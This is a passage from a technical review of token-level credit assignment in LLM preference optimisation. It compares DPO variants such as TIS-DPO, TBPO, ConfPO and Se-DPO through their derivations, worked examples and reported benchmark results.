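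There is little direct evidence that DPO learns sensible credit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. Both errors stood out, and the other tokens' rewards changed little. The model picked out the management position even after the wrong salary, which is encouraging, but this is an illustration with planted errors, and Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for a modified version of DPO partly by showing a pair of held-out responses on which DPO's token rewards look imprecise, but neither illustration shows how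 often DPO assigns credit correctly.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested a consequence of the theory. If a token's probability already reflects how good the finished answer is likely to be, then searching for the most probable continuation should find better answers. Keeping five candidate continuations at each step raised win rates by 10–15% over ordinary decoding, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the answers much longer and worse. The result fits the theory, but GPT-4 judged only complete answers, so the test doesn't show whether individual tokens received the right credit.

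*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) averaged the log-probability change of each vocabulary token over a validation set, for models trained from Mistral-7B. A small share of tokens accounted for the large changes. Good credit assignment could produce this pattern, but so could a learned shortcut. With a smaller beta, the log-probability of the token that ends a response changed more and the models generally wrote longer answers, which suggests that some of the concentrated credit was a preference for length.

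### Token-level DPO adds a baseline

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, rewrite the training objective so that it applies at each position. At every text so far, the policy should choose tokens with a high advantage while staying close to the reference model. The advantage of a token is the change it makes to the ordinary average reward of the reference model's completions, as in the third row of the table. For the policy that solves this problem, the advantage equals

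$$\beta\,(\rho_t+K_t),\qquad K_t=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

*K*ₜ measures how far the policy's predictions for the next token have moved from the reference model's. It is there because the log-ratio, averaged over the tokens that the reference model would write, comes to −*K*ₜ, while advantages must average to zero. In training, the current policy takes the place of π*, and the margin in the loss becomes

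$$m=\beta\Big(\sum_t(\rho_t^{+}+K_t^{+})-\sum_t(\rho_t^{-}+K_t^{-})\Big)$$

Despite the method's name, each log-ratio still has the same multiplier, beta. *K*ₜ depends on the text so far and on the whole distribution over next tokens, and is the same whichever token actually follows, so it cannot identify "Sydney" as the word that caused the answer to be rejected. Its purpose is to control drift from the reference model. Zeng and colleagues found that under DPO the policy drifted faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones, and the new term penalises that drift on the rejected side.

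The rewritten objective also doesn't solve the identification problem. Zeng and colleagues show that, for text, the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to the regret preference model, in which people judge behaviour by how good each decision was rather than by the rewards collected. The two agree because the advantages of a response's tokens add up to its total reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This is true of any policy's advantages, so choices between whole answers can't be used to determine which policy's advantages are the true credit.

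Zeng and colleagues report that token-level DPO produces better and more varied answers than plain DPO. The gain is less clear in other groups' results. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a competing method, finds that the two perform very similarly on three chat-quality benchmarks.

### Assuming a preference at every position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that such methods still model a preference between whole responses and merely spread it over the tokens. Their method, TBPO, assumes a separate preference at each position. It compares the third token of the chosen response with the third token of the rejected one, each after its own preceding text:

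$$P(y_t^{+}\succ y_t^{-})=\sigma\big(S(h_t^{+},y_t^{+})-S(h_t^{-},y_t^{-})\big)=\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_t^{+}-\rho_t^{-}-\log w_t)\big)$$

*S* is a token's score. In one version it is the advantage, and in the other it is the expected reward from that token onwards under the reference model. The state weight *w*ₜ corrects for any difference in quality between the two texts so far. If the chosen response is already in a much better position, its next token should not get the credit for that. The exact weight would take too much computation, so one version trains a small network to predict it and the other estimates it from the policy and the reference model.

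The training loss measures the mismatch between these token preferences and the policy's probability ratios using a Bregman divergence, which is zero only when the two are equal. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises this loss is optimal for Zeng and colleagues' objective. The proof requires a sufficiently flexible network and data that cover every combination of texts. It also assumes the token preferences are known, but the dataset records only which whole response was preferred.

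To fill this gap, Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the chosen response's probability of winning equals the product of its probabilities of winning at each position. The single label then counts as a win at every position. But if a three-token response wins at each position with probability 0.9, the product is 0.729, and the corresponding product for its rival is 0.001. The remaining 0.27 is the probability of mixed results, where each response wins at some positions. Token credit matters most in these cases, such as when a rejected answer is good except for one word, but the model has no label for them.

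The dataset can't test the assumption either. When the scores are advantages and the two responses have equal length, the ratio of the two products is the exponential of the difference in total reward, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts. The theorem therefore establishes that the training procedure is consistent with a particular token-level model, but not that people's choices contain token-level preferences. Nguyen and colleagues nearly concede this when they call TBPO a surrogate derived from sequence-level preferences.

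TBPO may still be a good training method. The table gives average scores from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. BPO is the closest control because it applies the same type of divergence to whole responses.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| Token-level DPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TBPO with expected reward | 61.0 | 70.4 |
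| TBPO with advantage | 60.7 | 70.5 |

TBPO's gain of 2.4 to 4.8 points over BPO suggests that working position by position helps, although TBPO also averages its loss over positions and ignores any part of the longer response that has no counterpart in the shorter one. Better model performance doesn't show that the token credit is accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues don't compare their token scores with human judgements of where an answer went wrong.

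### What can break the tie

Comparing fragments instead of whole answers would reduce the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* shows that fewer rewards fit the data when comparisons are more flexible, including ones between a single step and no step at all. Human marks and corrections supply similar information. Without them, one can adopt a convention. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that shaping makes token rewards non-unique and choose the DPO log-ratio as their standard. This makes the credit reproducible for a given policy and reference model, but does not ensure that it matches a reader's view of the error.

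Text that recurs across pairs can also help to locate credit, if we assume that a piece of text earns similar rewards wherever it appears. Suppose answers that open with "Canberra" beat answers that open with "Sydney" whichever of two endings follows, and swapping the endings makes no difference. Under that assumption, the credit goes to the opening word. But if rewards may depend on all the preceding text, the credit could still go to the ending, because the same ending could be worth more after "Canberra" than after "Sydney".

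Results in mathematics suggest that repeated contexts are useful. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained a log-ratio reward on labels for complete solutions and used it to score individual steps. The reward outperformed other step-scoring models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding responses helped more than adding problems, as expected if overlapping solutions help to locate errors. Adding step labels from an existing dataset did not improve the results further. However, a solution step is much larger than a token, and the correctness of an answer is a less noisy signal than a preference.

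With ordinary preference data, recovering token credit depends mostly on the network generalising from one text to similar ones. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit, separately trained reward model. The two ranked new responses from the training distribution about equally well. On other distributions, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the explicit model won over 90% of the comparisons across datasets.

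Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a likely cause. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model on four responses agreeing with a statement, labelled as chosen, and four disagreeing, labelled as rejected. Both models ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit model's fell to about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit model was consistently ranking agreement below disagreement when the wording was new.

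The mechanism resembles the one that made "Sure" lose probability to "No". Raising the probability of a chosen word lowers the probability of its alternatives, including its synonyms. For one-word responses and a network whose internal representations stay fixed, Razin and colleagues prove that training gives the implicit reward no information about how to rank words absent from the training data. In more realistic tests, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat data, the implicit reward again did worse than the explicit model on paraphrases and translations. But it did as well or better on mathematics and code, so the implicit reward has more trouble with changes of wording than with changes of subject.

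These accuracy tests score whole responses, so a model could pass them while rewarding the wrong tokens. A failure is more informative, because if the implicit token rewards of a paraphrased answer sum to a total that ranks it wrongly, at least some of those rewards are wrong. A method that turns them into training weights will reproduce the error.

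## How do two contrasting models and importance sampling produce token weights?

In TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues estimate each token's reward by comparing two contrastive models, one inclined towards good responses and one towards bad. They then use an argument from importance sampling to turn this estimate into a training weight. The method needs only ordinary preference pairs. The argument has several gaps, but one can defend the weights without it.

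### Reweighting towards an ideal dataset

Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Suppose a survey reaches 80 young people and 20 old people in a town where each group makes up half the population. Counting each young person's answer 0.625 times and each old person's 2.5 times makes the two groups count equally. Each weight is the group's share of the town divided by its share of the sample.

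In TIS-DPO, the sample is the real preference data, and the target is an ideal dataset that nobody has. Liu and colleagues define it as one in which the next token has the same expected reward *R*\* whatever the text so far:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim D^{*}(\cdot\mid h_t)}\big[r(h_t,y_t)\big]=R^{*}$$

Their reasoning is that DPO treats all tokens alike, so it should work best on data where no position matters more than another.

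Many ways of reweighting the real data would meet this condition. In the slides for their conference talk, Liu and colleagues say that they want the ideal distribution to be as close as possible to the real one. If KL divergence measures the closeness, the solution is exponential:

$$D^{*}(y_t\mid h_t)=\frac{D(y_t\mid h_t)}{w_t},\qquad w_t=k\,e^{\mu r_t}$$

*D* is the distribution of the real data and *r*ₜ is the token's reward. The number μ controls how far the reweighting shifts the average reward, and *k* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Both may vary with the preceding text.

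Suppose that in the real data, half of the continuations of a given text start with a token of reward 0 and half with a token of reward 1. If μ is 1, *k* has to be 0.684, and the two tokens get weights of 0.684 and 1.859. Dividing 0.5 by each weight gives ideal probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, so the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.269. A positive μ therefore gives the higher-reward token a larger weight but makes it rarer in the ideal data, and a negative μ does the reverse.

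### From the ideal data to a weighted loss

Training on the ideal data would mean looking for a policy that prefers tokens with a high advantage and stays close to the reference model. The advantage here is how much better a token is than the average token the policy would write at that point. To use real data instead, Liu and colleagues divide each advantage by the token's weight:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\frac{A_t}{w_t}\Big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

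Dividing the advantage by *w* has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty by *w*. When one solves for the advantage, the weight therefore moves to the other side and multiplies the log-ratio:

$$A_t=w_t\,\beta\,(\rho_t-J_t),\qquad J_t=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

The formula holds for the best policy, and training puts the current policy in its place. Adding up the advantages of each response and inserting the totals into the Bradley-Terry model gives the TIS-DPO loss:

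$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\Big(\sum_t w_t^{+}(\rho_t^{+}-J_t^{+})-\sum_t w_t^{-}(\rho_t^{-}-J_t^{-})\Big)$$

Without *J* this is the general weighted loss. Like *K*ₜ in Zeng and colleagues' token-level DPO, *J*ₜ makes the advantages average to zero.

The two terms have opposite signs because Zeng and colleagues use the reference model's advantages and Liu and colleagues use the policy's own. Token-level DPO therefore discourages drift on rejected responses, whereas TIS-DPO discourages drift on chosen responses, and drift on rejected responses raises its margin. The derivation requires the divergence of the policy from the reference model. Liu and colleagues' conference poster gives it in that direction, but their paper gives it in both directions in different places.

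### Gaps in the argument

Liu and colleagues motivate the ideal dataset with a theorem about noisy labels. It assumes that every token has a reward within fixed limits, and it bounds the chance that the chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. The poster states it as

$$P(S_w\le S_l)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2n_wt^2}{(b_w-a_w)^2}\Big)+\exp\Big(-\frac{2n_lt^2}{(b_l-a_l)^2}\Big)$$

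*S* is a response's average token reward, *n* is its number of tokens, and its token rewards can range from *a* to *b*. The subscripts *w* and *l* mark the winning (chosen) and losing (rejected) responses. The constant *t* can be at most half the gap between the two expected averages. The rewards of different tokens must be independent, which is a strong assumption for text.

For two 50-token responses with a range of width 1 and a gap of 0.4, *t* is 0.2 and the bound is about 0.04. Doubling the range or halving the gap raises the bound to 0.74. Noise is therefore more of a danger when token rewards vary widely or when the two responses are close in quality. But right after the theorem, Liu and colleagues write that a greater difference between the two average rewards makes the data noisier, which is the opposite of what the bound implies. They repeat the claim in their talk. The poster correctly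 states that widely varying token rewards make training less stable.

Even the correct reading gives little support to the ideal dataset. The definition equalises the expected reward at each position, but the bound depends on the range of possible rewards, which reweighting does not change. In the example with rewards of 0 and 1, tokens in the ideal dataset still have those two rewards, in different proportions.

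The signs of μ create a further difficulty. TIS-DPO uses a positive μ for chosen responses and a negative μ for rejected ones, so the ideal chosen data have lower rewards than the real chosen data, and the ideal rejected data have higher rewards than the real rejected data. If chosen and rejected responses both had the half-and-half mixture from the example, the average reward would be 0.269 for the ideal chosen data and 0.731 for the ideal rejected data. By the theorem, the risk of noise increases as the rewards of chosen and rejected responses get closer, and here the rejected data even have the higher average.

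The experiments also don't use the constants that the definition requires. Liu and colleagues set μ to 1 or −1 and *k* to 1 everywhere. Suppose the rewards after another text are 0 and 3, again in equal shares. With μ at 1, the average reward there becomes 0.142, compared with 0.269 in the first example. Making the averages equal would require a μ of about 0.77 there. With *k* fixed at 1, the reweighted probabilities in the first example also add up to 0.684 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues call their reweighted objective an unbiased estimate of the ideal one, but with these constants it would not be, even if they knew every token's true reward.

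Two steps in the derivation are also doubtful. The weight depends on the next token's reward, but Liu and colleagues treat it as the same for every possible next token when they solve for the best policy. Without this simplification, the normalising constant doesn't cancel. The formula for the best policy also comes from a problem in which the policy picks the next token, whereas the objective as written averages over tokens from the dataset.

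The opposite signs also affect the optimal policy's log-ratios. If we ignore *J*, each token's log-ratio is its advantage divided by *w*β. The table shows these log-ratios at β = 0.1 for tokens whose advantage equals their reward.

| Reward | Log-ratio, no weights | Weight if chosen | Log-ratio if chosen | Weight if rejected | Log-ratio if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.65 | 3.0 | 0.61 | 8.2 |
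| 1 | 10 | 2.72 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 4.48 | 3.3 | 0.22 | 67 |

In chosen responses, the best token gets a smaller increase than the middling one because its weight has grown faster than its reward. The derivation also requires the same token after the same text to have a log-ratio of 3.7 in a chosen response and 27 in a rejected one. A policy has only one probability for that token, so it cannot satisfy both. In effect, the derivation produces two optimal policies and then replaces both with one model.

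Choices between whole answers don't determine token rewards, so they don't determine which data count as ideal. One permissible definition of a token's reward is its advantage over the way chosen responses usually continue from that point. These advantages average to zero after every text, so the real chosen responses would already count as ideal, with *R*\* at 0 and every weight at 1. To get any other weights, Liu and colleagues need a further convention, which they supply with their two contrasting models.

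The weighting rule makes better sense as a heuristic for directing the gradient towards the good parts of a chosen response and the bad parts of a rejected one. The log-ratios in the table describe the optimum, which training rarely reaches. Liu and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, and in a run that short, the size of the gradient probably matters more than where the optimum lies.

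### Turning two probabilities into a weight

Since the true token rewards are unknown, Liu and colleagues estimate them from the two contrastive models:

$$w_t=k\exp\Big(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^{+}(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi^{-}(y_t\mid h_t)},\,L,\,U\Big)\Big)$$

π⁺ favours good responses and π⁻ bad ones. The clamp caps the log-ratio at *L* and *U*, which keeps a single token from dominating the loss. The limits are −0.5 and 1.5. Weights therefore run from 0.61 to 4.48 for chosen tokens and from 0.22 to 1.65 for rejected ones. They are computed once, before the final training run, and stay fixed during it.

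The earlier question about the capital of Australia can illustrate this with invented probabilities. If π⁺ gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and π⁻ gives it 0.2, the log-ratio is log 3, or 1.10. This is within the limits, so the token's weight in a chosen response is 3. If π⁺ gives "Sydney" 0.1 and π⁻ gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is −1.61. The clamp raises this to −0.5, so the token's weight in a rejected response is 1.65 instead of 5.

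A very good token in a chosen response can weigh at most 4.48 times as much as a neutral one, while the worst token in a rejected response can weigh only 1.65 times as much. A good token in a rejected response can weigh as little as 0.22 times as much. In rejected responses, the rule therefore lowers the weight of good tokens more than it raises the weight of bad ones. This addresses the complaint that DPO punishes the correct parts of a rejected answer, but a false statement gets much less emphasis than the fivefold weight that Yu and colleagues give to human corrections.

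The weights also stop shared openings from cancelling. If a shared token's log-ratio between the contrastive models is 1, TIS-DPO gives it a weight of 2.72 in the chosen response and 0.37 in the rejected one. The result is a net upward push 2.35 times as strong as the push on an ordinary token. If π⁻ gives a shared token a higher probability than π⁺ does, the net push is downwards. The preference label therefore has no effect on shared tokens, where the policy learns to follow π⁺ rather than π⁻.

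Liu and colleagues don't rescale the weights to an average of 1, so the weights can strengthen training overall. They probably do, because contrastive models that have learned the preferences should mostly give positive log-ratios on chosen responses and negative ones on rejected responses, and both produce weights above 1. If every log-ratio were 0.5 on chosen responses and −0.5 on rejected ones, every weight would be 1.65. Training would then be the same as with weights of 1 and beta raised from 0.1 to 0.165, and no token would count more than another.

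### Three ways to build the contrast

The simplest version needs no additional training. The original model processes each response under two prompts, one for the desired quality, such as harmlessness, and one for its opposite. The weights come from the difference between the two sets of token probabilities, so they can reflect only what the prompts describe. If annotators preferred an answer because it was shorter, a contrast between "harmless" and "harmful" would not capture that reason.

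In the second version, Liu and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. If both copies learned their data perfectly, the log-ratio would measure how much a token changes the odds that the text is a chosen response. For example, a word that follows a given text in 3% of chosen responses and 1% of rejected ones triples the odds, so its log-ratio is 1.10. But anything that happens to be more common in chosen responses gets credit, including phrases that had nothing to do with the preference, so Yu and colleagues' shallow bias would enter the weights directly.

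The third version trains both copies with DPO. One copy learns from the original preference pairs and the other from the same pairs with the labels swapped, so it learns to prefer the rejected responses. The log-ratio between the two copies is closely related to DPO's implicit token reward, except that training moves both models away from the starting model, in opposite directions.

This version therefore has the same peculiarities as the implicit reward. The table shows what two perfectly trained copies would give with beta at 0.1 for the earlier question about the heaviest land animal, in the version where the reference model recovers from "a" 20% of the time.

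| Token | π⁺ | π⁻ | Log-ratio | After the clamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an (chosen) | 0.83 | 0.00006 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.48 |
| elephant (chosen) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a (rejected) | 0.17 | 0.9999 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 1.65 |
| rhinoceros (rejected) | 0.0002 | 0.99999 | −8.6 | −0.5 | 1.65 |

The largest weight falls on "an" because it settles the answer, and "elephant" gets no extra weight. The log-ratios for "a" and "rhinoceros" are far apart, but the clamp makes their weights equal. Real training runs stop long before such extremes, so fewer tokens will reach the clamp's limits. Still, a small beta allows large log-ratios, and once many tokens reach the limits, the weights mainly indicate whether a token is good or bad and little about how good or bad it is.

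### Safety training with LLaMA2-7B

The main experiments use PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about harmlessness and helpfulness, and LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023. The test prompts include some from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, classified each response as safe or unsafe. Separate reward models scored harm (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better), and GPT-4 compared the answers to give a win rate. The table shows the results Liu and colleagues report.

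| Training | Judged safe | Harm | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 5.6 | 7.9 | – |
| Token-level DPO | 75.9% | 4.6 | 8.0 | 52.4% |
| PPO | 78.7% | 4.2 | 8.1 | 53.2% |
| KTO | 79.8% | 4.1 | 8.0 | 58.3% |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9% | 4.6 | 8.0 | 49.4% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 3.2 | 7.8 | 66.7% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7% | 0.1 | 8.0 | 79.3% |

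Using DPO-trained contrastive models reduces the share of unsafe responses from 25.6% to 3.3% without changing the helpfulness score. Using fine-tuned contrastive models also gives much better results than plain DPO, though helpfulness drops slightly. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, both versions score 4.3, compared with 4.1 for DPO.

The row for prompts is harder to trust. It matches the row for token-level DPO in every column except the win rate, including the MT-Bench score of 4.1. The match could be a coincidence of rounding or a copying error. The results for Mistral, the other model Liu and colleagues tested on this dataset, don't have this problem, and they show the version with prompts doing worse than plain DPO. On this evidence, prompting alone is not a dependable source of weights.

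Liu and colleagues say that contrastive prompts work well when a language model wrote the responses in the training data. One plausible reason is that a model's probabilities are more informative on text like its own. On unfamiliar wording, the model may assign low probabilities under both prompts, and the difference between them may have little to do with quality. Liu and colleagues also report improvements in summarising Reddit posts, at every level of sampling randomness they tried, and in experiments with UltraFeedback.

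Two control experiments test whether the estimated weights cause the improvement. When Liu and colleagues set all weights equal, 74.9% of responses were safe, about the same as DPO's 74.4%. The rest of the TIS-DPO loss, including its KL term, therefore contributes very little. With random weights, the share of safe responses fell to 21%.

If the random weights were comparable to the estimated ones, the second control would be strong evidence that it matters which tokens get which weights. But the paper describes the random weights as lying between the clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If Liu and colleagues drew numbers evenly from that range and used them directly as weights, about a quarter were negative. With a negative weight, training lowers the probability of a chosen token or raises that of a rejected one. A collapse in safety would then be unsurprising and would not show how accurate the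 estimated weights are. If the random numbers instead replaced the log-ratios in the exponential, all the weights were positive and the result is much stronger evidence, but the paper's description fits the first reading better.

Neither control accounts for the overall strength of training. Equal weights remove the differences between tokens, but they also remove any rise in the average weight and any imbalance between chosen and rejected responses. The upper limits of 4.48 for chosen tokens and 1.65 for rejected ones allow such an imbalance by themselves. This imbalance would help keep up the probability of the chosen responses, which often falls under plain DPO, even if the weights fell on the wrong tokens. Shuffling each response's estimated weights among its own tokens would have been a cleaner test, because it keeps their average and spread and removes only the information about which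 token each weight belongs to.

Safety may also suit this method unusually well, because the first few words often determine whether a response refuses a harmful request or complies with it. Two models trained to prefer opposite responses should assign very different probabilities to those words, and TIS-DPO would then give the opening of a refusal a large weight. A factual error in the middle of a long answer is less predictable from its wording. Liu and colleagues also show pictures in which the heavily weighted tokens look like sensible ones to emphasise. These examples are encouraging, but there are too few to establish how often the weights pick out the tokens a reader would choose.

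### Token rewards as a regulariser or a filter

Estimated token rewards don't have to be used as multipliers. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study of dialogue with autistic children, places TIS-DPO among the methods that weight tokens and distinguishes it from two other approaches. One of these, T-REG, obtains token rewards from comparisons that the model generates itself, much as the prompted version of TIS-DPO does, but uses them as a regulariser, an extra term in the loss. This term draws the policy towards the estimated token rewards, while the loss still includes the usual preference between whole responses.

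The choice between a positive weight and a regulariser affects what happens when the estimates are wrong. A positive weight can only change the size of a token's update, since the preference label fixes its direction. A regulariser can also push against the label. For example, it could raise the probability of a correct name inside a rejected answer, whereas TIS-DPO can at best penalise the name less, unless it also occurs in the chosen answer. But if the estimate is wrong, the regulariser could also raise the probability of an error. How much harm this does depends on the regulariser's strength relative to the main loss.

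SePO, which Lai and colleagues describe as a method of token selection, trains on a few key tokens by giving them a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. It chooses them using scores from a small model trained with DPO. Unlike the exponential rule, selection needs only a rough ranking of the tokens, so the scale of the small model's rewards doesn't matter. But a token just below the cut-off contributes nothing to the loss, so if the faulty word in a rejected answer is left out, training no longer penalises it directly. The small model must also divide text into the same tokens as the policy, or its scores won't line up with the policy's log-ratios.

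cDPO uses contrastive estimation to look for critical tokens in reasoning problems. Unlike in open-ended chat, one can check these estimates directly by restarting the model many times just before and just after a suspected token, and counting how often each set of continuations reaches the right answer. If 60% succeed from before the token and 10% from after it, the token has lowered the chance of success by 50 percentage points. This check measures the change in ordinary average reward, so the word "a" would still get part of the blame for the rhinoceros answer.

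## What can a model's own probabilities reveal about which tokens matter?

Ordinary preference training already computes the policy's probability for every token at every step, and DPO also computes the reference model's. If these probabilities show which tokens matter, they can be used to weight tokens with almost no extra computation, whereas the more successful versions of TIS-DPO must first train two extra models. ConfPO trains only on tokens to which the policy gives low probability, Se-DPO uses how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and PORT compares how chosen and rejected tokens rank within a batch. None of these quantities directly measures whether a token is at fault, and the three rules can give the same token very different weights.

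### ConfPO keeps the unlikely tokens

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, modify SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. SimPO scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens and trains the chosen response to win by a target amount *g*. ConfPO takes the average over only some of the tokens:

$$m=\frac{\beta}{|Q^{+}|}\sum_{t\in Q^{+}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{+}\mid h_t^{+})-\frac{\beta}{|Q^{-}|}\sum_{t\in Q^{-}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{-}\mid h_t^{-})-g,\qquad Q=\{t:\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\le\tau\}$$

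The loss is −log σ(*m*), as in DPO. *Q* is the set of tokens that ConfPO keeps, and the threshold τ is the average token probability of the response. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.7 and ConfPO keeps the last two, which fall below it. Each counts 2.5 times as much as under SimPO, because ConfPO averages over two tokens instead of five. The threshold changes as the policy changes. In two of the models, the share of tokens kept rose from about 40% at the start of training to 45–49% by the end.

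Yoon and colleagues argue partly from psycholinguistics, where a word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability in context) measures how much information it gives a reader. They also argue from gradients. A few tokens have much larger gradients than the rest, but measuring every token's gradient would take a separate backward pass through the network for each one. Probability offers a cheaper indicator, since by the chain rule

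$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\rVert=\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\rVert}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its probability divided by the probability itself. A less probable token therefore has a larger gradient unless the numerator shrinks in proportion. Yoon and colleagues found that the denominator accounts for most of the variation in this ratio, and that less probable tokens had larger gradients throughout training.

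This link holds for almost any text, because it follows largely from how language models compute probabilities. In the earlier toy model with one alternative word, an unlikely word also gets a far larger update, even if it is irrelevant to the preference. A large gradient shows that a token would change the model a lot, but not that people would want the change. The link was equally visible in chosen and rejected responses.

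The training experiments are better evidence. When Yoon and colleagues trained only on high-probability tokens, the model learned to tell chosen from rejected responses in the training data, but its answers to new questions got no better and sometimes worse. Training only on low-probability tokens worked better than training on all of them. The choice of tokens mattered, because keeping the same share at random lowered the length-controlled win rate from SimPO's 27.1% to 23.3% on one model and from 27.0% to 24.0% on another.

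The table compares ConfPO with SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder ones. A language model judges the answers against those of a fixed opponent. The length-controlled score corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SimPO → ConfPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw: SimPO → ConfPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO → ConfPO |
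|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 27.1 → 28.9 | 23.4 → 26.7 | 13.8 → 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 37.0 → 39.1 | 37.3 → 38.4 | 21.0 → 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 27.0 → 28.3 | 25.7 → 32.7 | 21.1 → 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 48.8 → 49.1 | 44.4 → 45.0 | 32.6 → 32.8 |

ConfPO does better in all twelve comparisons, but most of the gains are small. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates have standard deviations of about 1.6 points, and the length-controlled gains are between 0.3 and 2.1. The largest raw gain, 7 points for the Llama base model, came with answers that were 52% longer, and only 1.3 points remain after correcting for length. Yoon and colleagues also searched a grid of 18 settings for ConfPO but ran SimPO with its published settings, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

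Applying the same selection rule to DPO raised the length-controlled score by 5.2 points on the Mistral base model and 4.0 on the Llama base model. The DPO scores come from models that another group trained, so this comparison is less well matched than the one with SimPO. The exact threshold seems to matter little, since a fixed cut-off of 0.6 and a geometric average both did at least as well as SimPO.

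### Se-DPO discounts noisy positions

ConfPO uses a token's current probability, whereas Se-DPO uses how much training has changed it. Zhao and colleagues treat the implicit token reward, beta times the log-ratio, as a noisy measurement of a true token reward:

$$\hat r_t=r_t^{*}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_t)=\sigma_t^2$$

The preference margin is a weighted sum of these measurements, so it inherits their noise. Their proposition finds the weights that minimise this noise while keeping the total signal at a fixed level *C*:

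$$\min_{w\ge 0}\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t w_t|r_t^{*}|=C\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad w_t\propto\frac{|r_t^{*}|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

The first sum is the variance of the margin if the noise at different positions is independent. Raising a weight slightly adds variance at a rate of 2*w*σ² and signal at a rate of |*r*\*|. At the best setting, the ratio of these rates is the same for every token, since otherwise moving weight from one token to another could give the same signal with less noise. If two tokens have equal true rewards but noise variances of 1 and 4, their weights are 1.6 and 0.4 after rescaling to an average of 1.

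The constraint adds up the absolute values of the rewards. If one chosen token has a true reward of 1 and another has −1, with equal noise, the formula weights them equally and they cancel in the margin, but the constraint still counts them as a signal of 2. The proposition therefore minimises noise relative to the total size of the rewards, which doesn't necessarily make the comparison between two responses more reliable.

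Since nobody can observe the true reward or its noise, Zhao and colleagues substitute the size of the current implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's prediction:

$$H_t=-\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h_t)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid h_t)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and high when it spreads probability over many. Se-DPO and ConfPO tend to treat tokens differently at positions where many words would fit. Any particular word has a low probability there, so ConfPO usually keeps it, while Se-DPO treats its log-ratio as unreliable.

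To check that entropy indicates noise, Zhao and colleagues measured how much each token's implicit reward varied over the second half of a training run, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between this variation and entropy. But this measure counts every change in the reward as noise, including changes due to learning, and the argument for Se-DPO depends on those changes being informative.

Se-DPO uses a neural network with 65 parameters to turn the two signals into a weight, rather than using the proposition's formula directly. The preference loss trains this network along with the policy. That loss rewards a wider margin, so the network isn't trained to minimise variance. In an ablation, the plain ratio of reward size to entropy didn't consistently beat either signal on its own. Se-DPO's results therefore support the learned weights but provide little evidence for the proposition.

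### Fixed or updated weights

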